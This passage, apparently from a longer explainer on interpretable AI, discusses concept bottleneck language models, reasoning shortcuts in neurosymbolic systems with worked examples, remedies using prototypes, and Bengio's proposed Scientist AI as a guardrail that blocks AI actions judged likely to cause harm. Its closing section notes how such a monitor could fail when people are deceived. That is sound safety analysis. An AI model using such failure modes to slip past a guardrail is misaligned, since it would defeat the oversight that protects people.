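Incomplete concept lists are a bigger problem for language, where almost any concept may affect the next word. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built language models with named concepts in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). For generating text, they added unnamed values alongside the named concepts. An auditor can read and change the named concepts, but the unnamed values also carry information that shapes the text.

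### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Labelling every concept takes a lot of work, so many neurosymbolic systems learn only from final answers and rules. Such a system may learn what Marconato and colleagues call a reasoning shortcut, giving accurate answers that obey the rules even though its concepts don't mean what their names suggest.

The main example is a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose that for some image "red light" has a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" has a probability of 0.2. If the two are independent, the car should stop with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Swapping the two concepts gives the same result, so training on when to stop cannot reveal that the car has swapped them. Its explanations would still be wrong, since it would report a red light when it had stopped for a pedestrian. The mistake becomes dangerous if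 a new rule allows the car to proceed in an emergency unless there are pedestrians, because it might then stop for a red light and drive on when someone is in the road.

A network can also satisfy a rule without learning the concept at all. For example, a network that never classifies anything as a bird satisfies "all birds fly." *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this trivial satisfaction from learning a concept with the wrong meaning.

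An arithmetic example shows how much the training data matters. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits one at a time and learns only from sums. If it is trained on just 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, 60 ways of reading the four digits give both sums, and only one is right. For instance, the network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding 2 + 4 = 6 to the training data leaves six ways, and adding 2 + 2 = 4 as well leaves only the right one.

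Checking a task for shortcuts is much harder when the task is large. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the one between pedestrians and red lights. It proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no method can do it quickly for every task unless P = NP. Looking for pairs of concepts that could be swapped isn't enough, because a network might also read 1 as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1.

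### How well the remedies work

A few labels can greatly improve the concepts a network learns. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses prototypes, which are typical examples of each concept that the network compares with new inputs. With one labelled example per concept, the F1 score for DeepProbLog's concepts rose from 4% to 96% on a task with handwritten digits and from 25% to 94% on a task with coloured shapes. The low starting scores show how badly rules and answers alone can fail to determine what a concept means. The method also improved the concepts on a dataset of real driving images.

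The labels break a symmetry that the other data can't break, as the labelled colours did when they tied "red" to red on the colour circle. The prototype method also relies on the examples of each concept forming a cluster in the network's vectors. That is plausible for digits, but less so for a concept such as "is lying", whose examples may have little in common.

Other remedies need fewer labels. Developers can train a network on several tasks that use the same concepts, as the emergency rule would do for pedestrians and red lights. They can also require the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, which is harder if it has confused two of them. Or they can train several networks and treat a concept as uncertain wherever the networks disagree. This doesn't correct the concept, but auditors can see that they shouldn't rely on it. Marconato and colleagues conclude that finding effective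 remedies that don't require many labels is still an open problem.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a far more ambitious design, in which the readable outputs would be probabilities for explicit statements about anything in the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would try to explain the world without having goals of its own. One part would generate theories that fit the available data, and another would use them to answer questions:

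P(statement, given the data) = Σ P(statement, given the theory) × P(theory, given the data)

Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.7 and its only rival has a probability of 0.3, and a statement has a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The statement's overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, which takes the theories' disagreement into account.

A language model learns to continue text, so it may repeat a claim because people often make it. Scientist AI would instead treat the claim as evidence that somebody made it, then infer what might explain that.

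Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.1 that Greg is a nurse, and Greg says that he is. If a nurse would say so 80% of the time and anyone else 2% of the time, its credence should rise to

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.82

But if Greg is applying for a nursing job and forged papers are circulating among the applicants, perhaps 40% of those who aren't nurses would say the same. The credence that he is a nurse is then only 0.18. In both cases, the system should be almost certain that Greg said he was a nurse. Keeping this statement separate from "Greg is a nurse" would avoid a confusion that affects many truth probes, which can track what a text claims instead of what the model believes.

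Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high.

The proposal also faces a version of the shortcut problem. A probability labelled "Greg is a nurse" might come to measure whether a typical reader of the evidence would conclude that he is a nurse, rather than whether he is one. The two usually agree, so the data might not distinguish them. Training on statements with known answers, such as proved theorems, could help, as labels do with digits. But a guardrail matters most when people are mistaken or deceived, which is when reliable labels are hardest to get.

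The simpler designs exist as working software. *LTNtorch* (2024), for example, provides logic tensor networks for PyTorch, a widely used programming library. Bengio and colleagues' paper is a research plan and doesn't report a working Scientist AI. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.
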